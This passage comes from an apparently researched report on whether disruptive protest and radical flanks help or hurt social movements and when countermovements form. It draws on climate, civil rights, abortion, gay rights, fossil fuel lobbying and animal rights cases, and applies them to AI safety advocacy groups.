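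A similar pattern appears in German coverage of climate protest. Fridays for Future mostly holds authorised demonstrations, while Last Generation became known for activists who glued themselves to roads. In *From disruptive protests to disrupted news frames*, Meyer, Farjam and colleagues (2025) analysed 6,632 articles from 21 German news sources. They used software to identify how journalists presented each protest, then checked and refined the results by reading. According to the team's summary in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, journalists usually covered Fridays for Future in connection with its demands. Outlets of every political leaning covered Last Generation mainly in terms of extremism and crime, though right-leaning papers and tabloids did so more often.

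*Media Coverage of Climate Activist Groups in Germany* (2025), which covers major newspapers in 2022 and 2023, supports this. Articles about Last Generation contained less information about the risks of climate change and possible solutions, and portrayed the group as more violent and polarising. The two groups differ in more than their tactics, so neither study can show that tactics alone caused the difference.

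Press coverage of Just Stop Oil changed over time, although the group and its demand did not. Berglund and colleagues found that 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned the group in April 2022 clearly stated its demand. In June 2023 only 2 of 34 did, even though the newspaper had some sympathy for the group. Across the press, the share of articles that quoted activists roughly halved between those two months. In July 2023 the researchers surveyed a non-representative sample of 250 people and found that 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy.

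Press coverage depended on the newspaper's politics as well as the protesters' tactics. The Daily Mail used the term "eco-zealots" in 32% of its articles mentioning Just Stop Oil between March 2023 and March 2025. When other protesters sawed down cameras that enforced a London charge on polluting vehicles, the paper called those protesters "activists" or "vigilantes" and quoted members of the public who considered them heroes.

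In May 2023 more Britons supported a ban on new oil and gas licences than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. Berglund and colleagues don't blame Just Stop Oil or the hostile coverage of the group for this change. Conservative voters accounted for most of it, the Conservative government was arguing that new licences would make Britain less dependent on Russia, and hardly anyone knew that the ban was the group's demand.

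The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the opposition Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and a voter could turn against Labour's policy because of that remark without knowing what the group wanted. Any damage was temporary, though, as more people again supported a ban than opposed it by February 2025. The Labour government that took office in 2024 has kept to that policy.

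The clearer harm was to other protesters, because ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher protest laws. In the researchers' 2023 survey, only 29% of people favoured prison for non-violent disruption such as blocking a road, but in a 2024 survey that named Just Stop Oil, a majority welcomed the long sentences its members had received.

### What makes the difference

Part of the disagreement comes from study design. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, note that most findings of harm come from laboratory experiments with invented groups, while studies of real groups more often find no harm or some benefit. They suggest that experiments capture the annoyance of a first encounter, which may fade as people get used to a group. *Large-scale disruptive activism strengthened environmental attitudes*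 (Kenward and Brick, 2023) fits that pattern. It followed British opinion around a large Extinction Rebellion campaign and found that general environmental attitudes became stronger without becoming more polarised, though neither policy nor collective action changed much. However, Vandeweerdt used real protests and found some backlash.

Tactics that seem immoral do the most damage. Violence is the clearest case, as the 1968 results suggest, but a blockade that makes ordinary people late for work may also count. Meyer thinks road blockades in Germany may have been a moral transgression of this kind. Civil rights marchers were also highly disruptive, but their attackers looked worse than they did. A protest against a target the public already considers wrong, with signs that explain the urgency, should lose less support than one that mainly hurts bystanders.

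A protest's effect also depends on its audience. In *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that peaceful, lawful protest is best at getting sympathisers to join in. Disruptive protest seems better at winning policy concessions from people who resist the cause. A group seeking recruits might therefore be right to choose different tactics from a group pressing a reluctant government to give way. However, the reviewers found this pattern by sorting existing studies, and the Los Angeles riot fits it badly, because support for the policy rose most among people who already sympathised.

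Attention helps a cause most when few people have thought about the issue. In the survey that Berglund and colleagues commissioned, 82% of people already agreed that climate change was important, which left Just Stop Oil little room to raise awareness. Nittle reports the suggestion that a movement could therefore use extreme tactics when it is starting to take off and return to moderate ones once people have noticed. No experiment described here tests that sequence, but it fits the record of Just Stop Oil, whose demand appeared in most of the Guardian's articles about the group at first and in almost none fourteen months later.

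## Does a radical wing help or hurt moderate groups?

Radical protests can raise or lower support for moderate groups that took no part in them. These changes are called positive and negative radical flank effects. Most of the evidence suggests that peaceful radicals, even very unpopular ones, help moderate groups slightly or make no difference. Harm is more likely when radicals use violence or when outsiders treat all the groups as one.

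### Who paid for the civil rights movement?

Much of the research goes back to *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, in which the sociologist Herbert Haines tested the popular belief that Black radicals had damaged the US civil rights movement by provoking a white backlash. He ranked seven organisations from most moderate (the National Urban League) to most radical (the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, or SNCC). He then traced how much money each received between 1952 and 1970 from outside sources such as churches, foundations, companies and government. If the radicals had discredited the whole movement, the moderates' income should have fallen.

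Morgan (1990) summarises Haines's figures on the income of seven civil rights groups in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book. The moderates' outside income rose from 1957, and the movement's total grew dramatically in the 1960s. SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups, lost income after 1965. Because the total grew, donors can't simply have moved their money from the radicals to the moderates. Haines concluded that the appearance of radical alternatives had made white donors more willing to support the moderates. He saw the same pattern in Congress, which passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 in the middle of a racial crisis. Both laws granted things the moderate groups had wanted for years.

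Haines's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. Morgan points out that 46% of Haines's income figures are estimated or missing. Haines presents the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims as the frightening alternative to the moderates, but his data include no income figures for either group. The moderates' income also began to rise three years before SNCC existed, so something else must have started the increase.

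Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, object that Haines treated funding and attention as if they were political success. They contrast his conclusion with Wasow's evidence that violent protest in the same decade moved white voters towards the Republicans. Haines and Wasow could both be right, since the radicals may have increased funding for moderate groups while helping to elect a president who was less sympathetic to them.

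### Contrast and assimilation

Suppose a voter reads that activists have smashed the windows of an AI company, and the next day she hears from a research group that wants companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. The research group may seem reasonable to her compared with the activists, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Or she may see the two groups as alike, so that her opinion of the activists affects her opinion of the researchers, which is called assimilation.

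Radicals can also affect moderates without changing public opinion. Chenoweth and Schock describe how a radical group can create a crisis that officials settle by making a deal with the moderates, whom they find less threatening. The same crisis can lead the authorities to crack down on everyone, or scare ordinary people away from peaceful marches. These effects can occur together, so a finding of no overall effect may mean either that radicals don't matter or that the gains and losses cancelled out.

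### Does the moderate group gain?

Funding records can't show whether the radicals' militancy or the moderates' success came first, so Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two experiments with 2,772 people in total for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022).

Participants read about one group and then about a second, moderate group in the same movement. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four descriptions of the first group, which made either a moderate or a radical demand and used either moderate or radical tactics. The description of the second group was the same for everyone, so any difference in how people rated it must come from what they had read about the first.

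The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat lorries and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about the climate. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

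Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate one in both experiments, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale and from 69.31 to 73.15 on a 100-point scale. Dividing each gain by the spread of people's answers, the standard deviation, puts the two results on the same footing:

(5.25 − 5.01) ÷ 1.70 ≈ 0.14

(73.15 − 69.31) ÷ 27.8 ≈ 0.14

An effect of 0.14 is small. If you picked one person at random from each condition of the experiment, the one who had read about radical tactics would like the moderate group more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

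Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by much more than they raised support for the moderate group. In the first experiment, support for the group was 3.94 when it used moderate tactics and 2.99 when it used radical ones, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. There was no sign that radical tactics harmed views on the wider cause, such as people's willingness to eat less meat or their support for climate policy.

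The first group's tactics made much more difference than its demand. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust actions more than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good. The table shows average support for the moderate group in all four versions.

| What the first group demanded | It used moderate tactics | It used radical tactics | Gain for the moderate group |
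|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, moderate demand | 4.90 | 5.32 | +0.42 |
| Animal rights, radical demand | 5.12 | 5.17 | +0.05 |
| Climate, moderate demand | 68.44 | 73.52 | +5.08 |
| Climate, radical demand | 70.19 | 72.80 | +2.61 |

In both experiments, the moderate group gained more when the radicals' demands were moderate than when they were extreme, but the difference could be due to chance, especially in the climate experiment. If it is real, Stop AI, which combines illegal blockades with a demand for a permanent ban, would help its allies less than a group that used the same blockades to demand safety tests.

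Contrast seems to explain the gain. When the first group used radical tactics, people rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical and identified with it more. But the climate experiment also showed a trace of assimilation. People tended to assume that others approved of the moderate group, and those who assumed this tended to support it more. After the researchers accounted for this assumption, the remaining effect of the radical tactics on support was negative. The gain was similar for Republicans, Democrats and independents.

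Simpson and colleagues warn that their design probably favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes the difference obvious. Someone who hears about the radicals and the moderates months apart may remember only that climate activists throw stones. Testori (2026) adds in *Do Words Matter* that people may see a single report about one protest, with no moderate group to compare it with. The experiments also replaced a peaceful group with a radical one and gave both the same amount of attention, so they can't show what would happen if the radical group didn't exist.

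### Repeating the experiment

Similar experiments by other researchers have had less consistent results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave people invented newspaper articles about two groups in *The Radical Flank*. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in a third the main group was peaceful and the smaller one violent.

A British study with 485 participants was about a university that planned to serve less environmentally friendly food. It measured support for a peaceful group when another group was either peaceful or violent. The violent group harassed people who refused to sign its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for the peaceful group was 3.36 on a seven-point scale when the other group was also peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent. The difference is 0.50 standard deviations, more than three times the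 effect in the earlier experiments.

The American study had 455 participants and concerned a campaign to ban fracking in a county. This time the peaceful group gained no measurable benefit from appearing beside a violent one. Participants liked the violent group 0.54 standard deviations less when it appeared beside a peaceful group than beside another violent group, although its description was the same in both cases. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. The contrast between radicals and moderates may therefore hurt the radicals without helping the moderates.

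Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, then repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations). His participants were also less conservative than the original ones, and fewer of them were women. He chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.50. The margin of error is about 0.35 either way, so his result casts doubt on an effect that large but is compatible with 0.14, which would take about 1,600 people to detect reliably. The British figure looks like an overestimate, and the smaller figure from Simpson and colleagues is probably the better guide.

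None of these studies found that a radical group reduced support for a moderate one, and radical protest doesn't seem to reduce support for the movement in general either. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a property and sprayed paint on it. The more extreme protest put people off the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement.

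*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025), a German experiment, found that people disapproved of climate activists' street blockades, but their support for the activists' demands did not change significantly. Each participant read one of three reports of a protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin, in which activists demonstrated in a park, blocked the street, or blocked the street and met with violence from drivers. The sample was unusually friendly, though. Participants were recruited online, two thirds were men, and those who read about the protest in the park rated it 8.0 out of 11 on average. People who already lean towards a cause may be the least likely to abandon its demands because of a disruptive protest.

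### A week on the M25

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil blockaded the M25, the motorway around London, for a week, which let researchers look for a radical flank effect outside a laboratory. They chose Friends of the Earth, a large environmental organisation, as the moderate group. According to *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023), the polling firm YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people on 4 November, three days before the blockade began, and surveyed 1,415 of them again from 14 November.

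In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) report that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil over those two weeks also came to identify with and support Friends of the Earth more. A member of the team wrote in the magazine Big Issue that awareness of the protest made people more likely to support the moderate group. The paper's title describes only a link, which is safer because the study did not randomly assign who heard about the blockade. People who started paying attention to climate news that week may have come across both groups, and there was plenty of other climate news because the annual United Nations climate summit had opened in Egypt the day before the blockade.

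The gain also appears to have been small. Berglund and colleagues write that laboratory experiments support the radical flank effect but that surveys around real events do so only "to a very small extent". In their own research, 16% of the British public, 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservatives had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. A group that most people dislike may therefore have slightly helped a more respectable one, as the experiments would predict.

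One week of data is weak evidence about the effects of years of disruption. According to WWTF's *Relationship Status* (2026), Mayrhofer and colleagues followed two years of German climate protest and found that the radical wing's effect on moderate groups depended on who was reading the news. A campaign that looks only at the average reader could therefore miss a group that has begun to blame the moderates.

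### Armed wings

The argument for radicals is weakest when they use violence, but even then the evidence is less clear than either side tends to claim. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They counted a campaign as successful only if it fully achieved its aim. Of the 48 campaigns that ran alongside an armed group, 22 (46%) succeeded, compared with 35 of the 58 (60%) without one.

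The gap of about 14 points has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so it could be chance. The gap was wider when the armed group came from inside the movement, with 12 of 29 such campaigns (41%) succeeding. Chenoweth and Schock suggest that violence may do more harm when it comes from the campaign's own members than when an unrelated group is fighting in the same country. That fits the idea of assimilation, but the difference disappeared when they controlled for other features of the campaigns and countries.

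The more convincing sign of harm is lower participation. Campaigns with an armed group drew about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without one in countries of similar size. Bigger campaigns succeeded more often. Among campaigns with similar numbers of participants, the disadvantage of having an armed group shrank from about 14 points to about 3. An armed group may therefore hurt a peaceful campaign mainly by frightening people away. It is also possible that activists take up arms because too few people turn up to their marches.

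South Africa shows how hard it is to generalise about radical wings. An armed wing accompanied both the anti-apartheid campaign of 1952 to 1961, which failed, and the campaign of 1983 to 1994, which succeeded. Chenoweth and Schock judge that violence seriously damaged the earlier campaign and both helped and hurt the later one. They conclude more generally that peaceful mass campaigns often succeed despite violent allies but seldom because of them.

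Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, reached a similar result with a newer version of the same data. A radical wing made government repression more likely and more severe, and fewer people took part after the repression. Yet the campaigns did not necessarily make less progress overall. Most of these movements faced governments that were willing to shoot at them, so the figures are a poor guide for AI risk groups in a democracy. The fall in participation would probably apply there too, since people anywhere have reason to avoid a movement they associate with violence.

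Dasch and colleagues list some cases from democracies in which violence or sabotage coincided with losses for peaceful allies. Green parties received fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage, but this does not prove that sabotage hurt them, because activists may turn to it where the Greens are already doing badly. An unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. The paper also lists cases where radicals helped, including a radical campaign against fossil fuels that improved how the media presented the climate debate.

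The broadest summary, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen described in Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, found that many studies report gains for moderates, few find no change, and a negative effect "seems more likely" when radicals use violence. Null results may be rare partly because journals tend to favor studies that find an effect. Gamson's study of 53 American protest movements from 1800 to 1945, cited by Chenoweth and Schock, did find that militant groups made no difference to the success of less militant groups with similar aims.

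The review links violence to harm, but violent groups in the experiments did not harm the moderates and sometimes helped them. The most likely explanation is that the experiments leave out most of what follows a violent protest. Participants read a fair description of a separate, peaceful group, and nobody arrested its members or told the public that it was a front for the violent group.

### What decides the direction

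The most important condition for a radical wing to help moderate groups is probably that outsiders can see the two as separate. Every experiment described here made this easy by giving the moderate group its own name and record. In real politics, opponents have a reason to blur the difference. British ministers and right-leaning newspapers did this when they tied the Labour Party to Just Stop Oil. In one Daily Mail headline, the "eco-mob" boasted that it was shaping Labour policy. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, and its finance spokeswoman, Rachel Reeves, responded by calling the group "pathetic". Labour won the next election, but it had many other advantages by then, so nobody can say how much the distancing helped.

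McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015), in *Are You One of Those Women?*, studied the Texas women's movement from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, when it was campaigning for an amendment on equal legal rights. They found that conflict between groups contributed to a positive radical flank effect. The moderates could publicly distance themselves from the radicals, which gave them a way to appeal to politicians who would have been wary of both.

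Separation from the radical wing is not always enough to help moderates. In the American study by Dasch and colleagues, the article described a movement split over tactics, yet the moderates gained nothing measurable. Cooperation between the wings may also matter. A study summarised in Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'* found that the wings affected each other's progress mainly when they cooperated, and that cooperation made it easier for the moderates to distinguish themselves but increased the risk of repression. This seems to conflict with the Texas case. The two findings would be compatible if groups coordinated in private while disagreeing in public, but that would be dangerous for an AI safety organisation, because one leaked email would confirm its opponents' accusations.

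People also have to know that the moderate group exists. Voters who have never heard of the Center for AI Safety can't see it as reasonable by comparison with a radical group. PauseAI split with Stop AI over illegal actions, and that difference in tactics should help PauseAI, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart.

How people judge the radicals also matters. According to Climate Matters, people don't need to like the radicals, as long as they find the radicals' concerns understandable and don't think their actions cross a moral line, as violence against people does. Climate Matters also suggests that radical and moderate groups should stress the same grievances, because the radicals attract attention that the moderates can turn into constructive discussion. Simpson and colleagues advise moderates to draw attention to radicals who differ from them mainly in their tactics. The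 two recommendations are compatible, and both fit the experiments, where the gains were larger when the radicals' demand was moderate.

Pointing to more radical groups stops being a good strategy for moderates once somebody gets hurt. Chenoweth and Schock cite Rohlinger's research on the American anti-abortion movement, in which moderate organisations could benefit from more extreme groups' rhetoric but had to distance themselves when those groups turned to violence. A moderate group that has spent years pointing to radical groups will find it harder to distance itself convincingly.

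## When have past movements provoked organised opposition?

Movements usually face organised opposition once they start to win. The opponents can do damage that lasts for decades, but they rarely leave a movement worse off than if it had never campaigned. Of five well-known cases, the closest to a backfire is a campaign against an animal testing company in which some of the campaign's supporters used intimidation.

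### When countermovements form

A countermovement is a movement that organises against another movement's demands. In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued that one is likely when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies.

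These conditions explain why opposition often appears late. A company that would lose money from a new law may not bother to fight it until it looks likely to pass, and even then the company needs politicians who will listen. People also organise to defend their religious beliefs or social status. Meyer and Staggenborg expected these conflicts to last longest where power is divided, as in the United States, because opponents who lose in court can turn to Congress, a state legislature or a ballot measure.

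The first condition makes opposition hard to interpret as a warning sign, since a group without opponents may simply be failing. The law professor Reva Siegel has pointed out that utopians and cranks can demand whatever they like without provoking a countermovement, because they remain marginal.

Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 5% to 30%, and a hostile lobby then forms and cuts it to 20%. The bill is still four times as likely to pass as it was at the start. The campaign would have backfired only if the chance had fallen below 5%. If a less provocative campaign would have left the chance at 25%, the advocates made a mistake, but their campaign still helped the bill.

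### Abortion before and after Roe v. Wade

The best-known theory of backlash concerns courts. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg and the legal historian Michael Klarman argue that rulings that get ahead of public opinion tend to rouse opponents and achieve little. Greenhouse and Siegel (2013), who doubt the theory, take its message to be that winning can be even worse than losing.

The usual example is Roe v. Wade, the 1973 decision in which the US Supreme Court established a constitutional right to abortion. According to the common account, states were reforming their abortion laws peacefully until the Court cut the debate short, and public anger at the ruling created the anti-abortion movement.

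*Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* (Greenhouse and Siegel, 2011) shows that organised opposition to legal abortion began before the *Roe* ruling. In April 1967, America's Catholic bishops noticed that campaigns to relax abortion laws had spread from 12 states to 31 since the previous September. They set aside $50,000 for a year of national organising, which launched the National Right to Life Committee. By the end of 1970, 12 states had allowed abortion in limited circumstances, and four more had allowed it without restriction early in pregnancy.

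Abortion reform stalled in 1971 and 1972. It failed in twelve states, including Michigan, where opponents hired an agency to spend $250,000 on radio and television advertising. New York's legislature voted to bring back its old ban, and only the governor's veto stopped it. Yet in a 1972 Gallup poll, 64% of Americans agreed that the decision to have an abortion should be left to a woman and her doctor. A well-organised minority was already defeating the majority before the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade in 1973.

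All three of Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions were present. Abortion law reformers were winning, their success threatened a central Catholic teaching, and the Church's campaign attracted powerful allies. Before the 1972 election, Republican strategists urged President Nixon to attack abortion so as to win over Catholics who usually voted Democratic.

The years after Roe also fit the common account badly. Support for legal abortion in the first three months of pregnancy rose from 42% of Americans in 1972 to 54% in 1975, according to the Harris Survey. Republicans in Congress did not vote against abortion more often than Democrats until 1979, and ordinary Republicans did not become more opposed than ordinary Democrats until the late 1980s. If Roe alone had caused the division, it should have appeared sooner. The delay suggests that party strategists and religious leaders built much of the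 opposition.

The law professor Randy Beck accepts that the conflict began before Roe but thinks the breadth of the ruling inflamed it, according to University Faculty for Life, an association of academics who oppose abortion. He points out that each draft of the opinion was broader than the last. Greenhouse and Siegel had already argued that people who regard abortion as murder would not have accepted a narrower right, and that the Church had fought even the most limited reforms. Their argument is strong for committed opponents but weaker for voters who might have tolerated a narrower ruling and whom the movement later recruited.

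The countermovement eventually won in June 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned Roe and let states ban abortion again. But by then American women had had a nationwide right to abortion for 49 years, and reform through state legislatures had stalled before Roe. Without Roe, abortion rights would probably have been weaker for most of that time, so the long fight that followed is weak evidence that winning the case backfired.

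### Same-sex marriage

The argument for backlash is stronger for same-sex marriage, because state bans came so soon after the court rulings. In November 2003, in Goodridge v. Department of Public Health, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the state could not limit marriage to a man and a woman. Klarman (2005) reports in *Brown and Lawrence (and Goodridge)* that thirteen states wrote bans on same-sex marriage into their constitutions in 2004, when only four had such bans before. Republicans increased their Senate majority from 51 seats to 55, and Klarman thinks the issue probably helped them.

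The backlash against same-sex marriage may have re-elected President George W. Bush. An early poll had Bush beating an unnamed Democrat by 46% to 42%, and his lead grew to 51% to 35% once people heard the two sides' positions on marriage and civil unions. In Ohio, which decided the election, the group behind the state's same-sex marriage ban collected more than 500,000 signatures and registered over 54,000 new voters.

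Klarman argues that rulings provoke such reactions for three reasons. They make people notice an issue they had been ignoring. They look like interference by outsiders or unelected judges. They also change the order of reform, so the public may face a change it strongly dislikes before it has got used to milder ones.

In the 2008 edition of *The Hollow Hope*, Rosenberg gives a similar account of earlier cases. After a 1993 ruling in Hawaii suggested that same-sex marriage might become legal there, more than 30 states banned it by the end of 1999. Three couples and a private lawyer provoked this national reaction with a lawsuit that most leaders of the gay rights movement had opposed and two of the movement's main legal organisations had declined to join. The bans then helped make marriage a central goal for organisations that had not previously sought it.

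The political scientist Thomas Keck's *Beyond Backlash* (2009) counts the gains as well as the losses that followed court rulings for same-sex marriage. In Massachusetts, supporters of same-sex marriage survived all seven primary challenges in 2004 and unseated two opponents. By 2007, fewer than a quarter of legislators supported keeping a proposed ban alive. Rulings in New Jersey in 2006 and Connecticut in 2008 caused no visible backlash at the polls, though Californians narrowly voted in 2008 to reverse their own court's ruling.

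National opinion moved towards gay rights throughout. In 1989, 23% of Americans told Gallup that same-sex couples should have the same legal rights as married couples. After Vermont's highest court ruled for those rights in 1999, 40% agreed with a similar statement. The Hawaii case had also made partnership laws without the word "marriage" look like a moderate compromise, much as radical tactics can make moderate groups look reasonable. Keck still concedes that Klarman and Rosenberg make a strong case that Goodridge helped Bush in Ohio and Iowa and helped Republicans win three Senate races.

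The 2004 state constitutional bans on same-sex marriage did less immediate harm than their number suggests. Lawyers, Guns & Money, a political blog, notes that nine of the thirteen amendments repeated bans already in state law. But a constitutional ban stops both the legislature and the state's judges from changing course, so the amendments mostly made it harder to legalise same-sex marriage later.

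The judges may also have mattered less than Klarman's theory implies. Klarman accepts, in a passage quoted in an American Prospect review, that the reaction would probably have been similar in scope if legislatures had legalised same-sex marriage in Hawaii or Massachusetts. Maine offers some support. Its legislature legalised same-sex marriage in 2009 without a court order, and voters overturned the law that year but changed their minds in 2012, as The New York Review of Books recounts. Opponents seem to have objected more to the change itself than to who made it.

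### Did the public turn, or only its leaders?

"Backlash" can mean that ordinary people turn against a cause or that its existing opponents organise. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Elite Mobilization*, use the word only for a large, negative and lasting shift in public opinion. They think most of what journalists called backlash against gay rights was a campaign by organisations and leaders who had already opposed gay rights.

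The same team had already looked for a shift in opinion and found none. According to UC Irvine's *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*, they surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013, which gave them a baseline for judging the public's reaction to two Supreme Court rulings in favour of gay rights a few weeks later. They also ran experiments designed to provoke a backlash. *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (Bishin, 2016) reports that even evangelical Christians, the group most likely to object, did not turn further against gay rights. Other researchers did find that support fell after some earlier rulings, including one in 2003, but Bishin and colleagues think these drops were mostly short-lived.

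The hardest case for Bishin and colleagues is Iowa, where the state's highest court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009 and voters removed three of its judges the next year. They compared campaign donations in Iowa with those in other states, and looked at how many people voted in the main contests but left the question about the judges blank. They conclude that organised opponents drove the result. The campaign's effect is difficult to separate completely from voters' own reaction to the ruling, since a campaign can succeed only if enough voters respond to it.

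A movement can lose to organised opposition even when public opinion has not turned against it. The Iowa judges lost their jobs whether or not anyone had changed their mind about marriage. A campaign that watched only the polls in 2004 would have seen support for gay rights hold steady or rise while thirteen states amended their constitutions to ban same-sex marriage.

Hunter (2019) describes how the lawyers leading the same-sex marriage movement later put litigation in the background until polls showed majority support, and built their legal arguments on the messages that worked best with undecided voters. In *A gay marriage backlash?*, published in March 2013, Klarman expected that a national ruling for same-sex marriage would bring fierce criticism but that the issue would soon fade. The Supreme Court made that ruling in Obergefell v. Hodges in 2015, striking down the remaining bans eleven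 years after the amendments of 2004.

Same-sex couples ended up far better off than they had been in 1993. It is still unclear whether the early lawsuits sped up or delayed that outcome. Waiting for public support worked in the end, but support might have grown more slowly without those lawsuits.

### Fossil fuel companies and climate policy

Industry began opposing climate policy before there was a mass climate movement. In 1988, scientists and environmental groups were calling for cuts in emissions, and governments set up an international panel to assess the science. The next year, oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which questioned the science and lobbied against binding limits. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set such limits, but never ratified it.

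The best-known figures on funding come from *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), in which the sociologist Robert Brulle identified 91 American organisations, including think tanks and trade associations, that opposed action on climate change. Their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year from 2003 to 2010. Most of them worked on many issues, and Brulle could not isolate the share that went to climate, so the journalists who reported the total as spending on climate denial were wrong.

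Brulle's later study, *The Climate Lobby* (2018), measures spending on climate more directly. Organisations spent about $2.1 billion on lobbying Congress over climate legislation from 2000 to 2016, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying. The total covers both sides, but fossil fuel companies, utilities and transport companies spent far more than environmental groups and renewable energy companies. Climate's share of all lobbying was around 2% until 2006, reached about 9% in 2009, when Congress was considering the Waxman-Markey bill to cap emissions, and fell after the bill failed. Companies spent most when a law looked most likely to pass, as Meyer and Staggenborg's first condition predicts.

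The Waxman-Markey climate bill passed the US House of Representatives in June 2009 but never came to a vote in the Senate. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimates that lobbying cut its chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. The estimate is based partly on movements in the share prices of affected companies, so it depends on investors having judged the bill's prospects well. But even at 42%, the bill was far more likely to pass than if nobody had campaigned for it.

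Most of this opposition to climate policy would probably have arisen whatever the campaigners did. Any effective limit on emissions would have cost coal and oil companies money, whoever proposed it, so a politer movement would have had much the same opponents. Campaigners could influence how many allies those companies found, but they did poorly at this, since climate policy later divided American voters by party.

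### Huntingdon Life Sciences and the terrorism law

Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies. In 1999, two years after undercover footage showed staff mistreating dogs in its British laboratory, activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close the company down. They mostly put pressure on the businesses it depended on, such as banks, insurers, investors and customers. SHAC published the names of targets, sometimes with home addresses. Many supporters protested lawfully, but others sent threats and damaged property, and in 2001 attackers beat the company's managing director outside his home.

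The campaign nearly succeeded. Huntingdon lost its bank and its insurer, and the British government had to supply both services itself. In September 2005, the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of Huntingdon's parent company on the day its shares were due to start trading.

Governments then moved to protect the company. In 2005, Britain made it a crime to threaten or commit certain unlawful acts against businesses to harm an animal research organisation. In March 2006, an American jury convicted SHAC's US branch and six activists, largely over material on the group's websites, and a judge sent the activists to prison for between one and six years. Later that year, Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act with almost no opposition. The act explicitly covered threats and damage against people and companies connected with an animal business, whom SHAC had mainly targeted.

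The 2006 act exempts peaceful protest that the US Constitution protects, but five lawful activists sued, arguing that fear of prosecution had made them hold back from legal campaigning. Federal courts dismissed the case, ruling that the fear was too speculative. The lawsuit shows that a law aimed at one group can worry people who reject that group's methods, though it doesn't show how many others held back.

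Some crackdown was likely even without SHAC. Congress had already passed a weaker law to protect animal businesses in 1992, and prosecutors used it to convict the SHAC activists. Other groups had burned down laboratories and ski lodges, the industry was lobbying for tougher penalties, and after the attacks of September 2001 politicians were eager to act against anything they could call terrorism. But the new act's prohibitions matched SHAC's methods so closely that it would probably have looked different without the campaign.

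SHAC disbanded in 2014, and Huntingdon survived and merged with other companies a year later. The campaign failed in its main aim and left the wider animal rights movement facing a harsher law. It may also have deterred some companies from working with animal laboratories, though this is hard to measure. On balance, it looks more like backfire than the other cases do. All three of Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions held, and SHAC's intimidation made it very easy for Huntingdon to find allies, since few politicians wanted to defend the group.

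### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops provoked rich and powerful opponents and largely won. When American GM soya began arriving in 1996, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and farmers' groups called for labels and bans, and some activists tore up test crops. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products in the late 1990s. From 1998 to 2004, the European Union approved no new GM crops.

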